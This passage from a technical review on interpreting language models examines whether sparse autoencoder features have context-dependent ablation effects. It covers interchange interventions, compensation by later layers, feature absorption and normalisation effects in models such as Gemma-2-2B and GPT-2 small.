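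| Diffuse | 74 (31.0%) | 2,589 (24.4%) |
| Undefined | 159 (66.5%) | 5,960 (56.1%) |
| **Total** | **239** | **10,632** |

In both groups, features rarely had effects that pointed in a single direction or split cleanly into two or three directions. The effects of a typical SAE feature in two contexts are therefore likely to point in different directions, even when both contexts come from the same region. This makes the earlier comparison between halves of one region essential.

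The results varied by type of SAE. Among value-like features, 11 of the 12 mixtures came from the TopK SAE and none from the ReLU SAE, even though the ReLU SAE supplied 73% of the features. The TopK SAE also had the most features with a single direction, 14 out of 1,167, compared with 5 out of 7,715 for the ReLU SAE. The pooled percentages mostly describe the ReLU SAE and may understate how often the other two SAEs produce clear patterns.

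Some features also appear twice among the 239 pointer-like results, because a feature selected in two tasks counts twice. In the TopK SAE, four features qualified in both the copying task and the label-recall task. Features that help to produce a different answer in each prompt should have diffuse effects, so the diffuse effects in this group are not evidence of composite features.

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) used a simpler measure and also found mixed effects when intervening on single SAE features in multiple-choice questions. The selected features changed the answer margin by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.146 for random active features. Few answers changed, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. These results pool many features, prompts and kinds of intervention, so they are only weak evidence about whether any one feature reverses its effect.

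### Individual contexts and regional averages

FEGA's standard for agreement is higher than a region test's because FEGA compares the effects in individual contexts, while a region test compares averages, in which much of the variation cancels out.

In the earlier example, a region's true average effect has length 3 and its individual effects have a total variance of 90. Two individual effects have an expected cosine of about 9/(9 + 90) = 0.09, so the feature would fall far short of the 0.80 needed for a single direction. But if a second region has the same true average, averaging over 100 contexts in each region gives two averages with an expected cosine of 9/(9 + 0.9) = 0.91. With enough contexts, a region test would correctly find that the two regions have the same average direction.

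Two regions can also have clearly different average effects even if their individual effects overlap too much to form clusters with internal scores of 0.70. The scarcity of mixtures shows that few features switch cleanly between a small number of nearly fixed outputs, but composite features may still be more common than mixtures.

### Few contexts and fixed thresholds

A regime that covers a tenth of a feature's active set has a 43% chance of being missed with eight contexts and about a 0.1% chance of being missed with 64. Hoang and colleagues mark labels based on 8 to 31 contexts as exploratory even when they are fully checked, except for mixtures, which have their own stability check.

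Small samples can also create apparent structure. Eight vectors never span more than eight dimensions, so eight mutually perpendicular effects would pass the published test for an eight-dimensional space. With 64 such effects, eight dimensions would account for only an eighth of the variation, and the effects would fail the test.

Differences in the number of contexts per feature could affect the main contrast between value-like and pointer-like features. Spaces of two or more dimensions, variation around an average and roughly one-dimensional patterns together make up 14.0% of value-like features in the ReLU SAE, 36.3% in TopK and 30.3% in Matryoshka Batch TopK. These patterns are much less common among pointer-like features. But pointer-like features fire in at least 90% of the examples for their task, so they easily reach the maximum of 64 contexts, while many value-like features probably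 have only slightly more than eight. The counts combine spaces of three, four and eight dimensions, so they don't show how many labels depend on small samples. Recalculating the value-like results with the same, sufficiently large number of contexts for every feature would show whether small samples affect the contrast.

The order of the labels matters too. Hoang and colleagues test for a single direction first, then an axis, a mixture, a low-dimensional space and variation around an average, and keep the first label that fits. Suppose 57 of a feature's 64 effects point one way and the other seven point in a perpendicular direction. The score is

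C = (57² + 7² − 64) / (64 × 63) = 0.802

so the feature receives the label "single direction", although its effect is completely different in 11% of contexts. A researcher looking for a small region with unusual effects would have to examine K itself.

Still, the order can't explain why mixtures were so rare. Only 39 value-like features received one of the two labels that come before a mixture, so even if all of them were actually mixtures, the total would be 51 out of 10,632. The thresholds matter more. Hoang and colleagues describe them as reporting standards, not universal constants. More than half of the features in each group are undefined, so moderate changes to the thresholds could move many of them into other categories.

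### One layer, structured prompts and templates

All these results come from one layer of one model, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. About half of the model's layers come after it, and in those layers the context can still change a feature's effect. The effects of features closer to the output should point in more consistent directions. Hoang and colleagues suggest measuring the effects at successive layers to find where they begin to diverge. The prompts are also highly structured, and in ordinary text the same feature might take part in both factual recall and copying.

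Hoang and colleagues warn that even an accepted mixture doesn't establish that a feature has several meanings, because its directions may reflect prompt templates, token positions or differences between tasks. For example, ablating a feature for France might make "France" less likely after "The city is in the country of" and "French" less likely after "People in the city speak". The effects would form two clusters, one for each template, even though the feature represents the same country in both.

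In Guo and colleagues' pooled prompts, differences in answer and length accounted for a median of 63% to 82% of the association between a feature and the output, depending on the set of features.

To check an apparent mixture of effects, a researcher can first compare each context's cluster with its template and token position. If the clusters match the templates, the researcher can write new prompts that express each suspected condition in several templates. The new contexts should cluster by condition if the condition causes the difference, and by template if the wording causes it.

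## Finding the regions from intervention results

A researcher who doesn't know where to divide a feature's active set can run the interventions first, group the inputs on which they have similar effects, and then look for a condition that the inputs in each group share. The closest existing methods address a related problem, finding the inputs on which a hypothesis about a network's internal steps is true.

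### Interchange interventions

Such a hypothesis takes the form of a causal model, a short list of steps with named intermediate values. For adding three numbers, one causal model computes P = X + Y and then outputs P + Z. A network could get every sum right without computing P, so its accuracy can't confirm the hypothesis.

An interchange intervention tests the hypothesis with two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher copies the internal value that supposedly holds P from the source run into the base run. In an example from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). If the copied value is the first sum, the output should change from 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base-source pairs on which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts.

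A value may occupy only some directions of the internal state. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for them by training a rotation of the state, so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates gives the predicted output as often as possible. Let h_b and h_s be the base and source states, and let π be the projection onto the chosen directions. The swap, which *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes in this form, is

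h′ = h_b + π(h_s − h_b)

and leaves the rest of the base state alone.

Some swaps can succeed even if the hypothesis is false. With (2, 1, 6) as the source, the first sum is 3 in both inputs, so the hypothesis predicts that the output stays at 6. Copying a value that plays no part in the calculation would also leave the output at 6. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* therefore singles out "impactful" pairs, for which the hypothesis predicts that the output changes.

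An accuracy of 70% could mean that the hypothesis is roughly right everywhere, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. The results for individual pairs can distinguish these cases. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It made about 7 million swaps, one for every pair among roughly 2,600 examples, and then searched for groups within which every swap gave the predicted result.

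The search found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, each with many swaps that changed BERT's answer. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups of more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸. The largest group covers less than 4% of the examples. It has a recognisable theme, since its examples use only 13 of the 69 specific words (such as "elms" as a kind of "trees") that the examples depend on.

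### Different causal models for different inputs

A single failed swap keeps an input out of such a strict group. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tolerate some failures and let different inputs follow different causal models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. They then used DAS to look in each layer for seven candidate values: the three numbers, their three pairwise sums, and the full sum.

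The network kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and had fully added them by layer 11. Between those layers, no candidate except the full sum was accurate on all inputs. X + Y was the most accurate of the two-number sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can combine X and Y before it reaches Z. At a middle layer, the network may have added two of the numbers for some inputs but not for others.

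To describe such a layer, Pîslar and colleagues assign each input to one of the simple causal models. For each model, they swap every pair of inputs in both directions and score the pair 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether neither, one or both swaps succeed. They then build a group for each model, starting with the inputs that swap successfully with the most others and adding more as long as the group's average score stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the inputs in the largest group to that group's model and repeat the procedure on the rest.

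Leftover inputs go to the trivial model, which describes the network only as computing the full answer. This description is always accurate but doesn't explain the steps. Pîslar and colleagues call the accuracy of the swaps "faithfulness" and the share of inputs outside the trivial model "strength". A higher threshold for faithfulness leaves more inputs unexplained.

On layer 7 of the addition network, combined models explained more inputs than single models at thresholds from 0.9 to 1, but not at 0.8. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as NOT (X AND NOT Y), with 64 possible inputs. At a threshold of 1, where every swap had to succeed, single models explained at most half of the inputs at layer 10, while two combinations explained 75% and 88%. At a threshold of 0.8, every model explained all 64 inputs, so a hypothesis can score 0.8 overall even though it holds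 without exception on only half of the inputs.

Part of the advantage is automatic, because the procedure starts with the largest group of inputs that any single model can explain, and adding models can only increase the number explained. With enough candidate models, some inputs will fit one by luck. The faithfulness score also leaves out swaps between inputs assigned to different models. The procedure produces a list of inputs for each model, but a region test still needs a condition that describes those inputs.

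### Grouping interchangeable inputs

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add a step that looks for this condition. Their method works as follows:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap counts against the hypothesis and not against the network.
2. Choose a hypothesised value and find a location where swapping it works better than chance but not perfectly.
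3. Swap the value between every pair of inputs. Link two inputs if the swap gives the predicted output in both directions, and extract groups in which at least 98% of the pairs have a link. The remaining inputs form a group of their own.
4. Train a classifier to predict an input's group, and apply it to new inputs.

Finding the largest possible group would take too long, so the search in step 3 starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links. It repeatedly adds the input that keeps the share of linked pairs highest, and it returns the largest group it finds. The 98% rule can admit an input that does not swap successfully with any other member. For example, a group of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, of which 99 may lack a link, and those could be the 99 pairs that involve a single input.

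Li and colleagues demonstrate the method on a version of GPT-2 small that they fine-tuned to judge sequences of six tokens. The correct answer depends on whether the third and fifth tokens differ (o1), whether the first and sixth differ (o2), and whether the second and fourth are the same (o3). It is (o1 AND o2) OR o3, and the network gives it 99.7% of the time. They began with the crude hypothesis that some location holds the final answer. Swaps at one location in layer 7 had an accuracy of about 0.78.

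The location turned out to track only o3. Suppose it holds exactly o3 and each fact is true half the time. After a swap, the network combines the base's o1 AND o2 with the source's o3, but the hypothesis predicts the source's full answer.

| o1 AND o2 in base | o1 AND o2 in source | Share of pairs | Predicted answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 9/16 | Source's o3 | Source's o3 |
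| True | True | 1/16 | True | True |
| True | False | 3/16 | Source's o3 | True |
| False | True | 3/16 | True | Source's o3 |

The first two rows always match. The last two match only if the source's o3 is true, which happens half the time. The expected accuracy is

10/16 + ½ × 6/16 = 13/16 ≈ 0.81

which is close to the measured 0.78. A location with no relevant information would score about 0.53. The intermediate score therefore comes from a location that tracks o3 well, and o3 equals the answer whenever o1 AND o2 is false. The search recovered this division. One group consisted mostly of inputs where o1 AND o2 is false and the other of inputs where it is true, and swaps worked well within each group but not between them.

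The group in which o1 AND o2 is true provides weaker evidence, however. The answer there is always true, so no swap within the group is impactful and any location would pass. Under the same assumptions, all inputs with o3 true, which are half of the inputs, can also be swapped with one another, whatever their values of o1 and o2. A search that built this group first would divide the inputs differently.

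Li and colleagues then treated o1 AND o2 as a value of its own and repeated the procedure at an earlier location, where the inputs divided according to o1. Together, the two rounds recovered the whole formula and showed that the network doesn't compute (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3), which always gives the same answer but through different intermediate steps.

### Results in pretrained models

In the second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten clauses such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled the cup?" The positional hypothesis is that the model computes the number of the clause that mentions the cup, then retrieves the person from that clause. Li and colleagues tested this by copying the whole layer 15 state at the last token between 512 prompts. Only 24% of the pairs had a link.

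The densely linked group consisted mainly of questions about the first three clauses and the last one, while questions about the middle six mostly fell outside it. A classifier that used only the clause number selected new inputs on which swaps were 90% accurate and 81% of pairs had a link. If all ten clauses are equally common, this implies that only about 13% of the remaining pairs had a link. A classifier that used SAE features selected inputs on which swaps were 98% accurate and 97% of pairs had a link, so membership in the group probably depends on more than the clause number.

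Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already found the weakness in the middle by checking each position separately. With 20 clauses, the positional hypothesis explained only about 20% of the model's answers there. They identified two other mechanisms using prompts like these:

- **Base:** "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- **Source:** "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

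After the swap, the model should answer "jam" if the copied state holds the clause number (two), "ale" if it holds the name Ann, and "pie" if it holds a pointer to the answer word itself. How much each of the last two mechanisms matters depends on whether the answer comes early or late in its clause. When a question asks who loves tea, for example, the state at "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", because "Tim" comes before "tea" and attention can't draw on later words.

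Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three mechanisms in one causal model, whose probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to those of Gemma-2-2B on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity was 0.44 for a model that used only the exact clause number and 0.50 for one that treated all clauses as equally likely. The positional signal is still present in the middle clauses, but it gradually becomes less precise and often points to a neighbouring clause. The sharp boundary between the third and fourth clauses therefore comes partly from dividing the inputs into two groups. A researcher who finds regions this way should also plot the effect against position to see whether it changes suddenly or gradually.

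The third experiment concerned the language spoken in a city. Li and colleagues trained a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B's state so that swapping it between cities would change the model's answer about the language but not its answers about, for example, the continent or time zone. Swaps worked on only 14.3% of held-out pairs, and about 10% of pairs had a link. The method found two dense groups, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, and swaps within each group were about 98% accurate. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general.

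The 98% figure is weak evidence even for English and Spanish. Copying from one English-speaking city to another should leave the answer "English" unchanged, so a subspace with no information about language would also pass. The groups may just be the cities that share the two most common answers. A classifier using SAE features predicted the groups with 90% accuracy, but always guessing "other" would be right at least 55% of the time, because so few pairs had links that the two groups can hold at most about 45% of the cities.

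### Adapting the method to one feature

These experiments swap whole states or learned subspaces that may hold a hypothesised value. Swapping the activation of a single feature changes the state much less:

h′ = h_b + (z_s − z_b) · d

Here z_b and z_s are the feature's activations on the base and the source. If they are equal, the swap changes nothing. In the example network with two later units, the feature's activation was 1 in both regions, so all inputs would be perfectly interchangeable even though ablation had different effects in the two regions. For a single feature, it is therefore better to group inputs by the effects of ablating it.

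| | Interchange method | One feature |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Swap a subspace or a whole state | Remove one activation times its write direction |
| Hypothesis needed at the start | Yes | No |
| Comparison of two inputs | Do both swaps give the predicted output? | How similar are the two ablation effects? |
| Edited runs for 512 inputs | 261,632 | 512 |

The researcher calculates the cosine between every two ablation effects, as in FEGA, and links the inputs whose cosine exceeds a threshold. A group should have links between nearly all its members, not just a chain of links, because the effects at the ends of a chain can differ greatly. If the cosine is 0.8 between effects 1 and 2 and also between effects 2 and 3, it can be as low as 0.28 between effects 1 and 3.

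Individual effects may be too noisy for this. In the earlier example of a region with noisy effects, the expected cosine between two effects was only 0.09. The researcher can write several variants of each prompt that change only incidental words, and average their effects. If the noise comes from those words, averaging over 40 variants per prompt would raise the expected cosine to 0.8. The extra runs cancel much of the earlier reduction in runs, but averaging can reveal regions that don't show up in single contexts, where Hoang and colleagues rarely found separate directions.

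Keeping only the inputs that the model answers correctly makes less sense here. There is no hypothesis whose test the model's mistakes could distort, and excluding the inputs it gets wrong could hide a region where the feature causes errors.

The next step is to describe the groups with a short decision tree, like those for the Othello neurons, which gives a condition that a person can read and apply to new text. The tree should use only the text or the unmodified state at or before the feature's layer, because information from later layers could be the outcome in another form. SAE features may predict the groups well without explaining them. In the language experiment, the most important SAE features were only loosely related to English or Spanish, and Li and colleagues learned more from reading the grouped inputs.

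The researcher then uses the condition to divide new inputs into regions and compares the average ablation effects between them. If the difference disappears, the original groups may have reflected noise, or the condition may describe them badly. Reporting the share of inputs that fall outside every group, at several thresholds, keeps readers from assuming that two small, clear-cut groups represent the whole active set.

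Inputs with similar effects can involve different mechanisms. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes an automatic search that clustered contexts by a small model's activations, its gradients or both. In one cluster, the model seemed to predict the word "to" for a single reason. Closer analysis found one feature that promotes "to" after words that can take an infinitive, and another that promotes it after the object of a verb or preposition. Researchers should therefore also check what activates the feature within each group.

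## Other explanations for divergent effects

A difference between regions can recur on fresh prompts, with a fairly chosen token and replacement value, even when the feature is not composite. Hoang and colleagues found that divergent effects are common and that a feature can have them for many reasons.

Suppose that 20% of a model's features are composite, and that 90% of these show a difference between two chosen regions, as do 60% of the other features. Finding a difference then raises the probability that a feature is composite only from 20% to 27%. If follow-up tests explain away most of the differences in non-composite features, so that only 10% of those features still show one, a remaining difference raises the probability to 69%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why most of the evidence comes from the follow-up tests.

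### One operation on a changing value

The copying features described earlier follow one rule but affect a different token in each text. Some attention heads behave similarly. Ahmad and colleagues describe earlier work on a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. Ablating it would make "Paris" more likely in one text and "seven" more likely in another.

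To test for this, a researcher can measure whichever token fills a certain role in each prompt, instead of the same token everywhere. For a copying feature, the role might be "the token that followed the earlier occurrence of this phrase". The readout is the change in that token's logit minus the average change for the other tokens in the prompt. If ablation lowers the logit of "enlarged" by 2.0 in region A and that of "find" by 1.9 in region B, the raw effects have a cosine near zero, but the new readout gives about −2.0 and −1.9.

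The researcher has to define the role from the text before running the ablation. If the role is "the token whose logit fell most", every feature will seem to have one rule. "The correct answer" is also a poor choice, because a composite feature with two useful rules supports the correct answer in both regions. For example, a feature that raises "France" in questions about Paris and "Japan" in questions about Tokyo would look uniform, even if the two answers depend on separate rules.

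Changing the value in the prompt is a stronger test. The researcher replaces "enlarged" with another arbitrary word, leaves the rest of the text unchanged and repeats the ablation. If the feature supports copying, the ablation should now make the new word less likely. If the feature has a fixed rule for "enlarged", the ablation should still make "enlarged" less likely or have no effect. If the value is an intermediate result, like the sum behind a question about months, the test needs a readout of that result.

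### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can compensate for an ablation, and they may do so more in one region than in another. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the predicted token, and late MLP layers that normally lowered this token's logit lowered it less. They distinguished a component's direct effect, its own contribution to the logits, from its total effect, which also includes the responses of later layers.

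Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for single attention heads in ordinary text. They measured it as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair for the same head varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. They thought it unlikely that a single explanation accounts for self-repair.

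Ahmad and colleagues have since proposed one. They changed the dose of one or two important neurons in each of four models and measured how much 81 later directions contributed to a true-or-false verdict. For 68 of the directions, the contribution E followed a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γ · λ

where λ is the dose (+1 for no change, −1 for a full swap with the partner statement), and "own" and γ are constants for each direction. Of these directions, 52 had a negative γ. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights, because they oppose the neuron's signal even in the unmodified model. Removing the neuron also removes the signal they respond to, so their opposition shrinks, which looks like repair. The other 16, which they call relays, pass the signal on. The balance between the two groups may not be typical, because the study selected directions that write words related to truth or falsity.

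The response levelled off at doses beyond −1, and zero ablation can give much larger doses. So if the doses are larger in region A, counterweights may offset a smaller share of the ablation there.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) instead describes compensating heads as dormant backups. GPT-2 small has three main heads for completing sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Removing all three reduced the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads increased their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The backup heads were already contributing before the ablation, and their contribution grew gradually as more main heads were removed, which fits a connection that is always active better than a switch that turns on after damage.

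The amount of compensation can change a result completely. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated heads that retrieve the name in the same task and split the result into parts:

H = D − R − B − N

The drop in the correct name's lead after an ablation depends on the direct contribution lost, the change from heads that normally suppress the name, the net change from all the other heads and MLP layers, and the effect of the final normalisation. For a direct loss of 0.5, the lead fell by 0.38 in a model with 12 billion parameters but rose by about 0.05 in one with 410 million. This comparison is between models, but a similar gap between two regions would make the same feature look important in region B and useless in region A.

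Compensation varies with token type. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, in five of seven model families. They counted a correction whenever the contributions of two adjacent layers had a cosine similarity below −0.1. In Llama 3.1 8B, the newline token averaged 12.41 corrections and "sustainability" averaged 7.63. Every 1,000 tokens of earlier text added about one more. These counts describe whole layers, and the next layer reinforced some directions while reversing others, so they don't predict what happens to a particular feature. They are still a reason to match regions on token type and position in the text.

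### Freezing the later components

To measure an effect without compensation, a researcher stores the outputs of later components during the unmodified run. They then ablate the feature and run the model again, replacing the outputs of chosen components with the stored ones so that these components can't respond to the ablation.

Freezing all later components and the final normalisation would defeat the purpose of a region test, because the conditional rules lie in those components. Only the direct effect would remain, and it points the same way in every context, as in the earlier case of a single fixed matrix. Even a composite feature would then look uniform in direction.

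It is therefore better to freeze only the components that counteract the ablation. If freezing a component makes the ablation's effect larger, the component was compensating. If the effect shrinks instead, the component was passing it on and may be part of a conditional rule.

In the name task, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and held the eight backups at their original outputs. The correct name's lead fell by a further 0.57. Gupta and colleagues chose which heads to freeze on one set of prompts and measured the result on another. As a control, they used heads that had barely responded.

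Suppose ablating a feature lowers a logit by 0.2 in region A and by 0.8 in region B. If the logit falls by 1.0 in both regions once the compensating components are frozen, compensation explains the difference. If the ablation still affects different tokens in the two regions, compensation by those components does not fully explain it.

### Other features with the same content

An SAE may represent one concept with several features. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces a general feature with narrower ones, such as separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". In feature absorption, the general feature remains but does not fire on some inputs, where a more specific feature carries the general feature's content.

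*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear case in an SAE trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085 fires on variants of "short". When the model had to name the first letter of "short", ablating feature 1085 had far more effect than ablating any other feature.

The write direction of feature 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the state. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from feature 1085's write direction, ablating the rest no longer had a significant effect on the answer.

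Absorption occurs because training favors using few features. Every token that means "short" also starts with S, so one feature that writes both concepts can replace two features that each write one. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small artificial dataset where one concept occurred only together with another.

Feature 1085 could easily look composite in a region test, because ablating it makes "S" less likely in spelling prompts and might make words that tend to follow "short" less likely in ordinary prose. To check whether the SAE has merged two concepts, a researcher can remove one concept's direction from the feature's write direction and repeat the ablation in both regions. If the effect disappears in the spelling prompts but remains in the prose, the two effects come from separate concepts that share the feature.

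The cost of extra features can also make an SAE merge related concepts. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when a single direction for a family, such as fruit, is cheaper than separate features for k family members that are active together. This happens when the penalty per active feature exceeds

α² · k / (k − 1)

where α measures how far the members differ from the shared direction. With α = 1, the limit is 2 for two active members and 1.33 for four. A merged feature could affect apples in one region and pears in another because of how the SAE was trained, whatever units the model itself uses.

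A second feature can also hide the effect of the first. Suppose features X and Y, with activations x and y, carry the same content, and a later unit needs only one of them, so that a logit equals 3 · min(x + y, 1). In region A, x = 1 and y = 0, while in region B both equal 1. Removing X lowers the logit by 3 in A and by 0 in B, but removing both features lowers it by 3 in both regions. Joint ablation therefore shows that the shared content has the same effect in both regions. Because removing more features usually does more damage, the researcher should also ablate X together with matched random features as a control.

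To find Y, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate once with the main components present and once with them removed, then rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. In the name task, this method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. It was less accurate in 12 other cases, where its ranking had an average agreement of only 0.12 with direct measurements of repair (1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

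Ablating a pair of features may not be enough. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an SAE for GPT-2 small spread a position attribute with two possible values over at least ten features. Each feature fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, and the sets barely overlapped. In such a case, the experimenter needs to ablate the whole group.

### Normalisation and saturation

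Before calculating the logits, a transformer divides its state by a number S that is proportional to the state's length. An ablation can shorten the state, so that the smaller divisor S′ enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda give the resulting change in a logit as

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔD

where ΔD is the change in the direct effect at the original scale. Suppose ΔD is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02 in both regions. If the logit starts at 15 in region A, it changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. If it starts at 5 in region B, it changes by 0.10 − 0.51 = −0.41. The effect is twice as large in B because the model was less confident there.

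Normalisation can also change the direction of an effect. The first term adds a small multiple of the existing logits, so it pushes the output towards whatever the model already predicts. If the model predicts different tokens in A and B, this push differs too.

Estimates of normalisation's importance vary. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it repaired around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head mattered most, though they treat the figure as rough. When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, normalisation accounted for about 0.14 of the 0.97 logits of repair. Ahmad and colleagues attributed no more than 4.5% of the responses they checked to it. The estimates probably differ partly because the interventions did. Zero ablation of one head in Pythia-160M reduced S on every token examined, but swapping a neuron between two natural values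 does not necessarily shorten the state.

Ablating a single SAE feature changes the state's length much less than ablating a whole head does, but it also affects the logits less. The safest approach is to store the normalisation scales from the unmodified run and reuse them at every layer of the ablated run. Gong and colleagues did this in the name task, and their method became better at finding the backup heads (98% instead of 94%). If the difference between regions disappears under the stored scales, rescaling caused it.

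Saturation can also make one region look unresponsive. A ReLU unit that is already off stays off when an edit pushes it further down. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small model in which steering in the wrong direction had a measured effect of exactly 0.0, because the output function clipped negative values. When an edit has exactly zero effect in one region, it is therefore worth trying an edit of the opposite sign, which may show that the feature does matter there. Comparing dose-response curves in both regions reveals partial saturation.

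### Which other features are active

A feature's effect may depend on the features that fire with it. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often this happens. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one token and removed 384 random combinations of them. They then tested how well the sum of the features' individual effects predicted the results for held-out combinations.

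Adding up individual effects gave good predictions in the later layers. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the typical share of unexplained variance ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%. In earlier layers, the share reached 32%. Accounting for pairs of features improved the predictions in all 18 settings and raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

Steering was less predictable. Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 8B with combinations of 16 features, spread over many layers, as it answered multiple-choice questions. The sum of the features' individual effects explained 36% of the variance in accuracy, and including the effects of pairs raised this to 61%.

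A feature's effect can change sign even when the sum of individual effects leaves little of the variance unexplained. Suppose 15 features each raise a logit by an average of 1.0. A sixteenth, X, raises it by 1.0 if feature Y is present and lowers it by 0.6 if Y is absent. If the researcher keeps each feature half the time, the individual effects account for 3.76 units of variance and the interaction between X and Y for 0.16, so the sum of individual effects leaves only 4% of the variance unexplained.

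These results also concern combinations within a single prompt. The individual effects can add up almost perfectly in every prompt and still differ between prompts.

To test whether Y causes X to have different effects in regions A and B, a researcher can ablate X with and without Y in both regions. If Y is normally present only in A, the researcher removes it there and sets it to a typical value in B. If X then has in each region the effect it normally has in the other, Y controls what X does.

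This result would support the composite explanation, because "if X and Y are both active, raise this token" is a conditional rule. The small network with two later units worked this way. The competing explanation is that X interacts weakly with dozens of features, so its effect varies from context to context without following distinct rules. In that case, controlling for one feature at a time would change the effect only slightly.

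### When equal effects mislead

A feature can have equal effects and still follow more than one rule, as in the earlier example of a network with a single later unit. Finding separate triggers requires examining what activates the feature.

Compensation by later layers can make a feature's unequal direct effects look equal. If a feature directly contributes 1.0 to a logit in region A and 0.5 in region B, and later layers make up for 0.5 of the loss in A and none in B, ablation lowers the logit by 0.5 in both. If later layers compensate fully, ablation has no effect anywhere. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, slopes and ablation effects in the intact model, and differ only after the researcher removes the main component. A uniform effect of zero is therefore especially weak evidence about what a feature does.

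The readout may also miss a difference. Two ablations can produce the same logits for the next token but different ones for later tokens, so it helps to let the model continue the text.

Absorption also limits what a region test can show, because the test covers only inputs on which the feature fires. Feature 6510 might have a uniform effect on "sun", "seven" and "stone", but the test would omit "short" because the feature doesn't fire on it. The result would therefore hold only for the words on which the feature fires, rather than for all words that start with S.

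### Whether the feature or its readers are composite

Suppose a feature represents a plural subject. It makes "are" more likely where the sentence needs a verb and "their" more likely where it needs a possessive. Ablating the feature has different effects in these two regions, and the feature takes part in two conditional rules. It therefore meets the definition of a composite feature, though most people would say it represents one thing.

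One can reasonably argue that the later layers should be called composite rather than the feature, because the feature writes the same vector each time and only the later layers treat it differently. If someone retrained those layers to ignore the feature at possessives, the feature would no longer be composite, even though it had not changed. No single feature would be composite if its effect were measured immediately after its own layer.

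The case for applying the label to the feature is practical. Training shaped the feature and its readers together, and ablating the feature to change the verb also changes the possessive, which a description that mentions only verbs would not predict. Both arguments are compatible with calling a feature composite with respect to a particular readout. The layer-by-layer measurement that Hoang and colleagues suggest would show which layers to examine for the readers.

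A similar disagreement concerns the inputs that activate a feature. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat the set of these inputs as a concept in its own right. On this view, a feature that fires on tigers and cars has several meanings only relative to human vocabulary. They also cite an argument that neurons which seem to mix unrelated concepts often detect one coherent pattern. In a basic SAE, all the states that activate a feature lie on one side of a flat boundary, so they share a property even if no word exists for it. This is a good reason not to count a feature's meanings by human labels, but its different effects still need to be explained.

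### What a larger SAE can add

If a larger SAE replaces a feature with two, one firing in region A and the other in region B, the original may have been a mixture of the two. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how SAEs can combine independent concepts to use fewer active features. This concern doesn't apply to neurons, because the model itself defines them.

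However, splitting alone is weak evidence, because larger SAEs routinely split features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) finds that larger SAEs contain both finer versions of old features and new ones. According to the Matryoshka paper, only about a third of the features are new when an SAE doubles in size. Karvonen and colleagues also found that most types of SAE became worse at isolating concepts as they grew.

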